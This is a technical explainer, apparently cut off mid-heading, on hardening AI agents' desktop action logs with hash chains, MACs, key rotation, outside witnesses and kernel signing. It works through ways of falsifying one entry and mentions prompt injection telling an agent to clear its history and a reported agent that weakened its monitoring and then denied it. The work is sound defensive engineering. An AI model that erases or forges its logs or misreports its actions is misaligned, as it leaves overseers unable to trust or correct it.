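# Strengthening audit logs of AI agents on personal computers: protected keys, outside witnesses and encryption

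## What an AI action log is and who could falsify it

An AI action log is an entry-by-entry record of what an AI agent did, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent. Some products call a local one a "trust log". On a personal computer, the agent's own software usually writes this record to the same computer's disk. That is enough for everyday work, such as finding the command that broke a script. It is not enough when a customer complaint or an upcoming audit gives someone a reason to falsify the record, because several parties could have rewritten the file. Remedies, some of them decades old, include chained hashes, signing keys that software erases after use or that a chip never releases, outside witnesses, timestamps, remote copies, encryption, and second records from independent programs. Each remedy exposes certain falsifications to certain people and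 misses others, so an engineer first has to know what the log must prove and against whom.

### The agent, the harness and one entry

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, called a harness, to act. The harness offers the model tools (read a file, run a command, send a message), carries out the tool calls the model proposes and returns the results, which the model uses to work out its next step. The AI company Anthropic explains in the glossary for its coding agent that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A desktop agent is an agent whose harness runs on someone's own computer and acts on the files, programs and accounts there. Coding is the best-documented use, but Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists organising files, scheduling meetings and sending emails as tasks for agents on Windows.

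Take an office agent of that kind. It performs 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, one every 14.4 seconds on average. Action 1,437 is an email to the wrong recipient, and later someone wants to hide it. If the day starts at nine and the pace is even, the email leaves shortly before a quarter to three, and 563 more actions follow it. The harness, through which every tool call passes, adds an entry along these lines:

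| Field | Entry 1,437 |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:44:53 |
| Tool | Send email |
| Arguments | Recipient's address, subject, text, one attached contract |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message |
| Approval | A standing rule allowed the call; the harness did not ask the user |

Real logs hold more. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal leaves on disk: every prompt, model response, tool call, approval decision and token count, each with a timestamp. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for a log that has to serve in disputes. Five record what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, whether a human approved, what actually ran and what changed. The other three record where the agent's information, software and authority came from. In the example, if the model proposed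 the right address and a faulty address book substituted another, a log with one field for both the proposal and what ran would not show whether the model or the address book failed. The proposal deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, since it varies between providers, raises privacy concerns and may be covered by contracts that forbid logging it. For the approval field, the paper recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because without one "approved by user" is only text that the harness wrote.

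There are several competing formats for action logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes one in an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the body that sets internet standards. Its mandatory fields include the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a trust level.

Hardly anyone will read such a log from end to end, whatever its format. In *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) quotes Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source recorder for agents, as saying that the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 agent actions over five days, which the company found impractical to reconstruct by hand. At one entry a minute, the single day in the example would take more than 33 hours to read. Nobody will notice that entry 1,437 is missing, so software has to detect missing entries.

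### Why the user's own programs can rewrite the log

Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the user's home folder, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Codex also keeps its local state in the home folder by default, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* describes a desktop app for researchers that likewise stores conversation history on the user's computer. Claude Code and Codex both store each record as one line of text, so someone with a text editor can delete an entry in a few seconds.

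The harness runs under the account of the user who starts it, and the files it creates belong to that account. Ordinary file permissions control access by account, not by program, so any program the user runs can access the log, while a colleague with a separate login cannot. Anthropic says that Claude Code does not encrypt transcripts on disk and that file permissions are their only protection.

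The harness keeps these files mainly so that the user can resume or rewind a session, and no one designed them as evidence. By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days, though it keeps those from the desktop app longer. It also has a command that purges a project's history and a setting that stops it from writing transcripts at all. If an auditor finds a transcript missing after six weeks, that is weak evidence of tampering, because the default settings may have deleted it.

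Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* reports that the university disabled Anthropic's office agent for its members, largely because the history was stored only on users' computers and did not reach a central audit log. Anthropic has since begun to provide central records for its Enterprise customers. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a beta feature that gives compliance teams a transcript of each session from Anthropic's own servers. Codex can export tool approvals and results to another machine, but OpenAI ships it with the export turned off. Someone must have set up these channels before the day in question.

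### Hash, MAC, signature and encryption

Nearly every measure for strengthening a log combines four basic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some content. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-digit value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Someone who saved the hash of entry 1,437 in a safe place can later check whether even a single character of the entry has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so if the hash is stored next to the entry, a forger can change the entry and replace the hash to match.

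A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that also depends on a secret key. Suppose the harness and the auditor share a key, and the harness adds a MAC to entry 1,437. A forger who changes the address in that entry cannot compute a matching MAC without the key. The auditor could, because the same key is used to check and create MACs, so a MAC is weaker evidence for a court than for the auditor.

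A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature. The signer can give the public key to anyone, because it can't make signatures. If the harness signs entry 1,437, the customer, the auditor and the judge can each verify the signature but can't forge it. This protection depends on where the private key is stored, because a key in an ordinary file in the home folder is as exposed as the log it protects.

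Encryption turns readable text into ciphertext that only the holder of the right key can turn back. If entry 1,437 is encrypted, a thief who takes the laptop cannot read the recipient's address in it. But anyone who can write to the file can still delete the entry without reading it.

### What the log may have to prove

People who ask whether a log is "tamper-proof" usually mean one of five properties, and a log can have some of these without the others.

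| Property | Meaning | How entry 1,437 could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed recorded entries since the harness wrote them | Someone replaces the wrong address with the right one |
| Origin | The entry comes from the agent and harness it names | Another program wrote the entry, or an employee sent the email and blames the agent |
| Completeness | The log contains every action that it should contain | The email went out and the log has no entry for it |
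| Freshness | The log on show is the latest version | Someone puts back the copy from 14:30, which ends at entry 1,375 |
| Time | The action happened when the entry says it did | Someone turns back the clock, so that the email seems to precede the rule against it |

Of these, completeness is the one people most often assume they have. Zorz distinguishes it from integrity with the example of an owner who deletes one embarrassing day and reseals the remaining entries, which leaves the file internally consistent. An entry can be missing because somebody removed it or because the harness never wrote it. Cryptography can often expose a removal if a trace of the longer log survives elsewhere, but an entry that was never written leaves nothing in the file to compare. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder, which guarantees the events that reach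 it but not that all events do.

Origin is harder to establish on a desktop than the definition suggests. If the agent sends email through the employee's mail account, the mail server attributes the message to the employee. Such arrangements are the rule in companies. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys and the rest let them borrow human credentials. A signature on the log entry proves only that somebody used a certain key, and whether that was the harness depends on who else could reach the key.

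Confidentiality, which concerns who may read the log, is a separate aim from accuracy. It matters a good deal here because the transcript records everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and any password that a command prints. But confidentiality neither guarantees that a log is accurate nor is required for it to be.

### Five adversaries

The weakest threat is accidental damage. A crash in the middle of a write, a full disk or a faulty synchronisation tool can cut off or garble entries. Such accidents do not recompute the hashes to match the damaged entries, so even an unkeyed hash next to each entry is enough to detect this kind of damage.

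The next class is the same-account attacker, which acts with the ordinary rights of the logged-in user. It can edit, delete or replace the log, and it can read any key stored in the user's files. It cannot normally change the operating system or open files that belong to other accounts. Typical examples are a malicious software package that an agent installed on a model's suggestion, and a user who opens the log in an editor. OpenAgentLock is a tool that checks agents' actions and keeps a signed local record of the decisions. Its *Threat model* lists the compromised package first among the adversaries it addresses. It excludes malware that already runs in another process, because the tool only monitors what passes through the harness.

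The agent itself can belong to this class. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run in the terminal, including one that deletes a line from a text file. The agent need not be hostile to do this. It may remove old session files simply because the user asked it to free up disk space. It may also follow hostile instructions inside a web page, document or email that it reads, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a message could tell the office agent to clear its history. A model may also misreport its own conduct. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. This is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

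How much of this an agent can do depends on the settings. Harnesses may ask the user before risky commands or have a second model review them. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, Codex runs by default in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces and that typically confines the agent to the current project folder. The agent then cannot reach a log elsewhere in the home folder unless someone uses a documented setting to turn the sandbox off. Microsoft goes further by giving each agent its own Windows account, a feature that in December 2025 was still a preview that an administrator had to switch on. Microsoft also lists a tamper-evident audit log among its principles. Even with a separate account, the agent can obtain write access to folders such as Documents and Desktop, so a log stored there would gain little protection. Sandboxing the agent also doesn't stop other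 programs that the user runs from altering the log.

An administrator-level attacker, whether malware with the highest privileges or a person with the administrator's password, has full control of the operating system. Such an attacker can read every account's files, take keys out of the harness's memory, set the clock and replace the harness with a version that omits emails. OpenAgentLock does not claim to protect against this attacker, since its own components depend on an uncompromised host. Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish entries written before the attacker takes over the computer from those written after. They assume that the attacker then tries to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to create a fork, which is two versions of the log that share a beginning and then differ, for two different readers. Nothing can guarantee the truth of entries written after the takeover, but earlier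 entries remain checkable if something survives out of the attacker's reach, such as an earlier copy on another machine or a published hash. Entry 1,437, for example, can still be safe if the takeover happened at four o'clock, but not if it happened at noon, before the entry was written.

The log owner is the person or organisation that runs the agent, holds the log and may gain from changing it. In the example, this could be the firm whose contract went astray. The owner normally has the administrator's powers, plenty of time, lawful access to the keys and the choice of which file to hand over. Unlike an intruder, who has to alter an existing log without leaving traces, the owner can write the whole day afresh, from entry 1 to entry 1,999, and sign every line with the genuine key. Kuan told Zorz that a vendor who offers a customer its own logs on trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance".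 A measure that runs entirely on the owner's computer gives little protection against the owner, however good its cryptography. On a private computer, the owner and the logged-in user are often the same person. In a company they tend to differ, and an employee who wants to hide the email may have only same-account rights, which makes the employee much easier to catch than the employer.

A thief who has only the disk or a backup falls outside this scale of power, because the thief can read the log but cannot change the one on the running computer. The threat is to confidentiality, and encryption is the remedy. But if the backup also contains the signing key in readable form, the thief can produce new entries that verify as the harness's own, so the theft also undermines proof of the log's origin.

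## Test what a hash chain on the same computer detects

Many tools advertised as tamper-evident logs for AI agents rely on a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Anyone can check the chain without a secret, and hashing takes little computation. The check detects an edit if the person changes one entry and stops there, but not if they also recompute the hashes in the rest of the file, unless someone else already has a hash from the original log.

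### How the chain works

A chain makes each hash depend on every entry so far. The rule is:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, entryᵢ is the content of entry i, and ‖ means concatenation. Nothing precedes entry 1, so the format needs an agreed starting value h₀. SafeClaw's *Building Tamper-Proof Logs for AI Agents*, which explains the log of a tool that allows or blocks agents' actions, uses 64 zeros as h₀.

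In the office agent's log, h₁₄₃₇ depends on the email to the wrong recipient and on the 1,436 actions before it. Each later hash depends on the previous one, so changing one letter of the recipient's address changes all 564 hashes from h₁₄₃₇ to h₂₀₀₀. The final hash is only 64 characters long, but it commits to the whole day's log because nobody knows a practical way to find a different list of entries that produces the same value.

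To verify the log, a program repeats the calculation from the top:

1. Check that entry 1 refers to the agreed starting value.
2. Compute each entry's hash from its content and the hash before it.
3. Compare the result with the stored hash and report the first mismatch.
4. Check that no entry number is missing and that the times never run backwards.
5. Compare the log's length and hashes with any values that someone outside received earlier.

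The procedure in Sharif's draft standard is similar but omits the comparison with outside values, although the draft elsewhere recommends storing a hash of each session in a separate system. A failed check usually identifies a place in the file. CapFence, another tool that controls what agents may do, prints a line such as "Chain broken at entry 847," according to its documentation, *Audit Chain*.

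### Fix the encoding of each entry

Hash functions work on bytes, and a program can write the same entry as bytes in several ways. In JSON, a common text format for logs, the recipient may come before or after the subject, and a number may appear as 14.4 or 14.40. If the harness writes the entry one way and the auditor's program another, the hashes differ and an unaltered log fails the check. Sharif's draft therefore allows only one published rule for writing JSON, RFC 8785. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead use a binary format with a fixed field order.

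The encoding must also represent different actions differently. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a logger for Claude Code and Codex that failed to do this for Codex commands, because it joined the parts of each command with spaces before hashing. A command with the single argument "a b" and a command with the two arguments "a" and "b" became the same text and so had the same hash, although one prints "a b" and the other "ab". No later check can recover the difference. Zhou constructed the two commands by hand and did not show that Codex itself sends them in that form.

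Line breaks also need care, because if the log has one entry per line, a line break inside the email's text could start what looks like a new entry. *enclawed* (2026) describes a hardened gateway for personal AI assistants. The gateway neutralises such characters so that the bytes on disk match the bytes that were hashed.

A hash chain does not protect a field that is left out of the hash. TYPO3's *Audit evidence*, the documentation of a password vault for websites, reports that early versions of the vault's log hashed who had accessed a secret and when, but not whether the access succeeded, so a forger could change the recorded outcome without breaking the chain. An engineer should check that the hash of entry 1,437 covers the recipient's address as well as the time and the tool's name.

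Logs that nobody has tampered with can also fail verification. If two tool calls finish at once and both writers attach their entries to h₁₄₃₆, the chain splits. Zhou's logger makes writers take turns, and 20 simultaneous calls produced one intact chain with all 20 entries. Software updates can also make verification fail. The documentation of waxseal, an open-source logger for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, mentions a production system that added fields to its hashed entries without marking the change, after which every older entry failed verification. waxseal now stores a fingerprint of the field list with each entry and reports an unknown format as "unverifiable" instead of "broken". An auditor who finds a broken chain should therefore rule out a software update before accusing anyone of tampering.

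### Falsify entry 1,437 in five ways

Suppose the harness sends the latest hash and the entry count to an outside auditor once during the day, and the forger starts in the evening. At the agent's steady pace, a hash sent at 14:00 covers 1,250 entries and one sent at 15:00 covers 1,500. The email went out at 14:44:53, so only the 15:00 hash covers it.

| Falsification | Detectable from the file alone? | With the 14:00 hash? | With the 15:00 hash? |
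|---|---|---|---|
| Change the address, leave the later hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the address, recompute the later hashes | No | No | Yes |
| Cut off the log after entry 1,436 | No | No | Yes, the log is too short |
| Replace the whole log | No | Only if one of the first 1,250 entries differs | Yes |
| Keep two forks that differ from entry 1,437 on | No | No | Yes, the hash fits at most one fork |

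If someone changes only the address in entry 1,437, the verifier recomputes h₁₄₃₇ and finds that it differs from the value stored in entry 1,438. Deleting the line or swapping it with its neighbour also breaks a link. These checks are enough to catch an employee who makes a quick change in a text editor or an agent that removes one line.

**Recomputing the later hashes.** The forger changes the address and runs the ordinary hashing program from entry 1,437 to the end, which requires no secret or special skill. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds to write a chained entry, so all 564 entries take about 27 milliseconds. The resulting file is identical to the one the harness would have written if the email had gone to the right person, so examining its hashes cannot reveal the change.

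The auditor who kept the 15:00 hash can detect the change by computing h₁₅₀₀ from the file and comparing the two. If the auditor also has the 14:00 hash and that one still matches, the change is in entries 1,251 to 1,500. To find out which entry changed and what the original address was, the auditor needs an old copy of the log.

A hash commits to whatever the file contains when the hash leaves the computer. If the forger had changed the address at 14:50, the 15:00 hash would have covered the false version. The exposure window is the time, or the number of entries, since the last hash left the computer. The email was in that window for about 15 minutes.

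**Cutting off the end.** *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes safety screening for AI agents that design genomes, explains that a hash chain doesn't reveal this change because every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A cut log therefore looks like a complete, shorter log. Zhou tested this with 600 entries. Cuts to 550 and to 350 entries both passed the local check, and an auditor who held a hash of the first 400 entries caught only the cut to 350.

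In the example, a log that stops at a quarter to three would look odd if the agent worked until five. A forger can avoid this by removing entry 1,437 before the agent's next action. For example, waxseal reads the last hash from the file before each write, so in its basic mode the next action would become the new entry 1,437. The only trace would be a pause of 29 seconds instead of the usual 14. Sharif's draft adds a closing entry with the session's length and a hash over all its links. A log cut short lacks that entry, but so does the log of a crashed session. A forger who recomputes hashes can also write a new closing entry.

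**Replacing the whole log.** The log owner can rewrite the whole day's log without the email. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for securing robots controlled by language models, states that chaining alone does not prevent this. TYPO3's documentation describes a rebuilt chain as "perfectly self-consistent". If the owner invents every entry, any hash from the real log exposes the rewrite, even one sent at 9:05. But if the owner copies the first 1,436 entries unchanged, only a hash from after the email exposes it.

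**Keeping two forks.** The owner keeps one version with the real address for the insurer and another with the corrected address for the customer. Both start with the same 1,436 entries and pass verification. The insurer and the customer can expose the fork by comparing their final hashes, but only if they know of each other. The auditor's hash helps either of them unless the owner sent different hashes to different people, which outside witnesses have to prevent.

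In their paper on tamper-evident logging, Crosby and Wallach assume that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy. They require it to prove to auditors that the current log is consistent with what the auditors saw earlier. Four of the five falsifications go undetected because, with only a single file, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

### Why a key in a readable file adds little

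One repair is to replace the hash with a MAC, so that extending or recomputing the chain requires a secret key. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on safeguards for autonomous agents, proves that an attacker without the key cannot alter entries in such a chain undetected. This helps when an attacker can write to the log but not read the key, for example when the log is in a shared folder and the key stays on the laptop. Even then, the attacker can cut entries off the end without detection, because the remaining MACs are still correct. The paper's guarantee against cuts depends on a separate checkpoint of the log's length.

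On a personal computer, the log and the key often belong to the same account. In Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for the company's agent governance toolkit, the program that writes the log also receives the MAC key, and the sample code contains the key as plain text. If a developer keeps that arrangement, an attacker using the same account can open the script, copy the key and compute 564 new MACs.

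Signing with a readable key may even make matters worse, because forged entries then carry a signature that the customer will probably trust. Changing the key after every entry protects older entries from such forgery, and keys held by the operating system or a chip are harder to copy.

A statement with a valid signature can also contradict the log. Zhou's logger issues signed receipts that repeat details of a log entry. Zhou used a genuine test key to sign five receipts, each with a false decision, tool name, reason, rule or time. The original verification program accepted all five because it checked the signature and the chain but did not compare those details with the entry. After Zhou added the comparisons, the program rejected the same receipts.

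### What the Agent Flight Recorder test measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on an artificial log of 10,000 entries. They tried each attack at eight positions spread through the log and two at the very end. They added protective layers one at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that verification caught.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and sealed groups | Chain, sealed groups and published hashes |
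|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain raised no false alarms but missed changes to the final entry, one of the ten positions tested. Each entry in this recorder stores the hash of the previous entry but not its own, so a change to the final entry, which has no successor, goes undetected. The next layer fixes this by sealing every 100 entries under a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits to all 100 entries. SafeClaw and CapFence also store each entry's own hash, so they should catch a careless edit of the final entry, but not its deletion.

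The test program must have left the later hashes unchanged when it made its edits. If it had recomputed them, each edited log would have been a valid chain, and the chain alone would have caught none of them instead of 90%. The test therefore provides no evidence about edits with recomputed hashes, which a competent forger would attempt. The 100% for sealed groups needs the same caution, because a forger who can rewrite the log can also rebuild a tree of hashes stored beside it. The paper limits its detection rates to the evidence it assumes the verifier has, and it says that detecting a cut after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

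The researchers deliberately included the last entry among the ten positions, so 90% is not the chance of catching a typical edit. If they had picked one of the 10,000 entries at random, a careless edit would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping the chain, but a forger who knows the design would choose the entry deliberately.

To test fork detection, the researchers recorded a second branch separately and compared it with hashes they had published from the original. All ten forks failed the comparison, for the same reason that the auditor's 15:00 hash exposes a fork in the office agent's log.

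The full system added little time or storage. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, against 20.3 for plain logging. The difference is about 27 microseconds, or roughly a twentieth of a second over the office agent's 2,000 actions. The paper's abstract says that the system "adds" about 48 microseconds, but that is the total. The comparison with plain logging understates the time the chain takes, because the recorder also switched to a faster binary format. Writing that format without a chain took 6 microseconds, so the chain itself accounts for about 42. Entries grew from 272 to 512 bytes, which adds about half a megabyte per day. The slowest 1% of entries took 30 milliseconds or longer, because the recorder prepares a signed message for publication after every hundredth entry.

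Zhou measured a much larger delay, a median of 85 milliseconds per action. This includes checking the action against a policy and forcing the record onto the disk before the action may proceed. Zhou did not time these steps separately, but hashing probably accounts for very little of the delay. At 2,000 actions a day, the delay adds up to nearly three minutes, most of it spent protecting entries from loss rather than forgery.

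### Limits that toolmakers state themselves

The makers of current tools concede much of this. waxseal's documentation says that anyone with write access can recompute a chain that has no key, and it advises users to send the latest hash somewhere an attacker doesn't control. The tool also counts failed writes, which leave no gap in the chain, but only a second record can reveal actions that never reached the logger. CapFence's makers warn that an attacker with file access can delete the entire database, and that an intact chain doesn't prove that CapFence wrote the entries. Patchwork's *Tamper-Proof Layers* says that the agent logger's basic log belongs to the user, so an attacker with the user's rights could delete or rewrite all of it. Patchwork addresses this with a second copy under the administrator's account.

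Some of the same makers make stronger claims elsewhere. SafeClaw says that verification does not detect complete replacement of the chain, but further down the same page it says that a valid chain with no gaps proves that nobody deleted an entry. The later claim is wrong, because a replacement chain can leave out any entry and still have no gaps.

A hash chain that never leaves the computer cannot prove that the log's owner has not edited entries (integrity) or deleted them (completeness). The usual slogan is that a chain proves integrity but not completeness, and Kuan used it when announcing halo-record on the forum Hacker News (brian_kuan, *Show HN*). A reader asked why someone who can delete a day and re-seal the chain could not also edit an entry and re-seal it. Nothing prevents this, and Kuan replied that the protection comes from regularly sending hashes to an outside party.

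In the same post, Kuan invites readers to delete a line from a demonstration log and see the report flag the deletion. An engineer choosing a tool should go further by editing an entry in a copy of the log, rerunning the tool's own hashing from that entry to the end of the file, and verifying the copy again. If the copy passes, the engineer should ask where the last hash was sent before the edit and who can still produce it.

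## Protect earlier entries by replacing and erasing keys

If a harness protects a whole day's log with one MAC key, anyone who copies that key can forge any entry from that day. To limit the damage, the harness can replace the key after every entry and erase the old one. A thief then finds only the current key, which cannot produce valid MACs for earlier entries, so those entries can't be changed without detection. This property is called forward integrity. The method needs no special hardware and little computing time, but it requires a starting secret that someone keeps off the computer, and it fails if copies of the old keys survive.

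### Three entries and a break-in

According to Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Bellare and Yee were the first to define this property for logs. Their scheme replaces the key at the end of each time period. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, also set out to protect a log on a machine that an attacker may capture, and they replace the key after every entry. Reduced to essentials, the method is:

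tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, entryᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Kᵢ)

Before the first action, the harness and the auditor agree on a key, K₁. For each entry, the harness computes a MAC value, called the tag, with the current key and stores it with the entry. It then derives the next key using a one-way function, F, and erases the old key. A program can quickly compute K₂ from K₁, but nobody knows a practical way to recover K₁ from K₂. Schneier and Kelsey compute each tag over a hash-chain value, so it also covers all earlier entries.

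Suppose an attacker takes over the office computer at 14:45:10, 17 seconds after the email to the wrong recipient.

| Event | Key that makes the tag | Key in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1,436 | K₁₄₃₆ | K₁₄₃₇ |
| Entry 1,437, the email | K₁₄₃₇ | K₁₄₃₈ |
| Entry 1,438 | K₁₄₃₈ | K₁₄₃₉ |
| Break-in | None | K₁₄₃₉, which the attacker copies |

To change the recipient's address without detection, the attacker needs a new tag made with K₁₄₃₇, but that key no longer exists on the computer. The auditor can still compute K₁₄₃₇ by applying F to K₁ 1,436 times, and will find that the altered entry does not match its tag. This check requires only K₁, a secret from the start of the day, whereas a plain hash chain would have required a hash that left the computer after the email.

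The attacker can also apply F to K₁₄₃₉ and tag any later entry, true or false. In their patent, Schneier and Kelsey accept that nobody can trust entries written after the takeover. Ma and Tsudik see no way to avoid this unless a remote server or trusted hardware regularly renews the keys. Even when every tag is correct, the log doesn't show whether or when a takeover happened. The auditor has to establish that from other evidence before deciding which entries the method protects.

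The auditor should also check every tag, not only the last. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a verifier without the secret checks the hash chain and sends the final hash and tag to a trusted server. Ma and Tsudik show how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker changes the email, recomputes the hashes and leaves the old tag on entry 1,437, then uses the stolen key to make a valid tag for the final entry. The server approves the final tag, and the change is detected only if someone with the starting secret checks the whole log and finds the outdated tag on entry 1,437.

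### Use one running tag against truncation

Replacing keys does not by itself protect the end of the log. The intruder can delete entries 1,437 and 1,438, which Ma and Tsudik call a truncation attack, and the other 1,436 entries will still have correct tags. The intruder cannot add new entries after those, because the next one would need K₁₄₃₇, so the log must end at a quarter to three, as it would after a crash.

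Schneier and Kelsey's scheme closes each log with a final record and then erases the last key. An intruder who shortens the log cannot forge that record for it. But the record may be missing only because of a crash or because the working day is not over, as with the closing entry in Sharif's draft. The auditor could instead compare the log's length with an expected number of entries, but agents do not act at a fixed rate.

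Ma and Tsudik's remedy is a single tag for the whole log, which the harness updates with every entry:

Tᵢ = H(Tᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Kᵢ, entryᵢ))

The harness overwrites the old tag and erases the MAC that went into the new one. After entry 1,438, only T₁₄₃₈ exists. To pass off a log of 1,436 entries as complete, the intruder would have to present T₁₄₃₆, which the harness has overwritten. T₁₄₃₈ doesn't match the shortened log.

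This works only if no readable copy of an earlier tag survives. If the harness had saved T₁₄₃₆ in the log, the intruder could cut the file there and present the saved value as the final tag. Storing unencrypted tags beside each entry allows the same attack, because the shortened log still has matching tags.

Ma and Tsudik add an opening entry and have the harness register its starting keys with a trusted server, so that an intruder can't delete the entire log and then claim it never existed. The harness also keeps a second running tag to guard against a dishonest auditor, who knows K₁ but not the second tag's starting key. Only the trusted server knows that key.

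A public-key version lets anyone verify the log without being able to forge it. Ma and Tsudik tested three signature schemes on a 1.73 GHz laptop, which took 5.55, 11.66 and 30 milliseconds per entry. Hartung later broke the two faster schemes and found errors in their security proofs (*Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, 2017). The slowest would need about a minute of computing time for the office agent's 2,000 entries, which is acceptable. An engineer should still check the current research on any such scheme before relying on its proof.

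### How XLog updates and hides the tag

A single running tag has a practical drawback. If verification fails, the auditor learns that something changed but not where. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, solve this with a construction called XLog, which saves intermediate tags in encrypted form. The logger holds a secret state S, a key K and the running tag T, which starts as all zeros. For each new entry M it does the following:

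1. Update the tag: T′ = T ⊕ G_K(M).
2. Derive the next state S′ = F_S(0) and the next key K′ = F_S(1).
3. To save an intermediate tag, also derive a mask X = F_S(2) and write T′ ⊕ X to disk.
4. Overwrite S, K and T with the new values.

G is a MAC, and F is a pseudorandom function, meaning that nobody without its key can tell its outputs from random values. The symbol ⊕ is XOR, which combines two values bit by bit. Applying it twice with the same value restores the original. Two return lines in the paper's pseudocode appear to be swapped. According to the paper's text, the update returns the mask only when the logger wants to save a tag.

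After entry 1,438, the running tag is the XOR of 1,438 MACs. To drop the email and the entry after it, an intruder would have to cancel two of those MACs, but the keys that made them are gone. A saved copy of the tag from entry 1,436 doesn't help either, because its mask came from a state that the logger has overwritten.

XOR is safe here only because every entry has its own key. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, points out that if two entries shared a key, someone could swap them without changing the result. The paper also warns against using the same value as both state and key. The Linux logger KennyLoggings does this, so Bellare and Yee's security proof doesn't cover it, although a different proof is possible.

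Suppose the logger saves a masked tag after every hundredth entry. If the auditor's recomputed values match the saved tags at entry 1,400 but not at entry 1,500, the first 1,400 entries are genuine, provided the attacker had not taken over by the time entry 1,400 was logged. If the saved tags are intact, the change is somewhere in entries 1,401 to 1,500.

Zhao and colleagues define the guarantee, which they call forward authenticity, as a game. The attacker chooses a list of q entries, and an honest logger tags them with secret keys. The attacker then receives everything that a break-in would yield: the current state, the current key, the running tag and a masked tag for every entry. With these, the attacker submits a new log and a final tag. The attacker wins if any of the original q entries is missing or different and the auditor's computed tag still matches. Their two main results together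 give:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Adv(F) + Adv(G) + 2^−τ

Adv(F) and Adv(G) measure how well an attacker of similar speed could distinguish F and G from random functions, and τ is the length of the tag in bits. With good functions and the 64-bit tags that Zhao and colleagues use in practice, the attacker can do little better than guess the tag, with a chance of about 1 in 18 quintillion. An attacker wins the same game against KennyLoggings every time, because it stores its tags in the clear. The game assumes that erased values are gone and that nobody read the secrets before the break-in, and on a personal computer those assumptions are much more likely to fail than the mathematics.

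### Sign before the attacker can act

Erasing a key protects only entries that the logger has already signed. Linux normally holds records of system activity in a queue before passing them to the logging program. According to Hoang and colleagues, Paccagnella and others showed in 2020 that an intruder can gain administrator rights and edit the record of the intrusion while it is still in the queue. Paccagnella's team therefore built KennyLoggings, which signs each record inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, before the record enters the queue.

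KennyLoggings saves time by preparing 200,000 keys in advance, which leaves 3.2 megabytes of secrets in memory. Hoang and colleagues' logger, QuickLog2, needs only 48 bytes of secrets and a running tag. It signs a 256-byte record in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 nanoseconds for KennyLoggings.

Nitro, the logger that Zhao and colleagues built around XLog, also signs in the kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel without recompiling it. Each processor core has its own state, key and tag, so it can sign without waiting for the others. Nitro can keep signed records in memory for a while and write to disk less often. Zhao and colleagues measured 10 to 25 times better performance than earlier systems under stress, and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs such as Firefox.

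They also counted how much log data each system lost in seven stress tests:

| Logger | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit, without tamper protection | 0% | 4.94% |
| eAudit with XLog added | 9.75% | 52.11% |
| QuickLog2 | 30.92% | 98.03% |
| Nitro | 0% | 2.17% |

Zhao and colleagues describe Nitro's loss as near zero and contrast it with losses of 31% to 98%, but that range comes from QuickLog2 alone. The poor result for eAudit with XLog shows that Nitro's advantage comes from its handling of queues and processor cores as well as its cryptography. Even a 2% loss is a problem when a log is used as evidence, because a record lost before signing leaves a gap that nobody can detect, and one lost afterwards makes an honest log fail verification.

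An office agent with 2,000 actions a day doesn't need this speed. Nitro also records system calls, such as opening a network connection, but not the recipient of an email, so it can't replace the action log. The program it runs outside the kernel takes up about 345 megabytes of memory by itself. A harness can still adopt XLog and the principle of signing entries immediately. If the agent runs a command that copies the current key from the harness's memory, and the harness logs the command only after it finishes, the attacker has the key for the entry that should expose the theft. The harness should instead record and sign the proposed call, replace the key, run the tool, and then add the result as a separate entry.

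### Keep the first key elsewhere and the old keys nowhere

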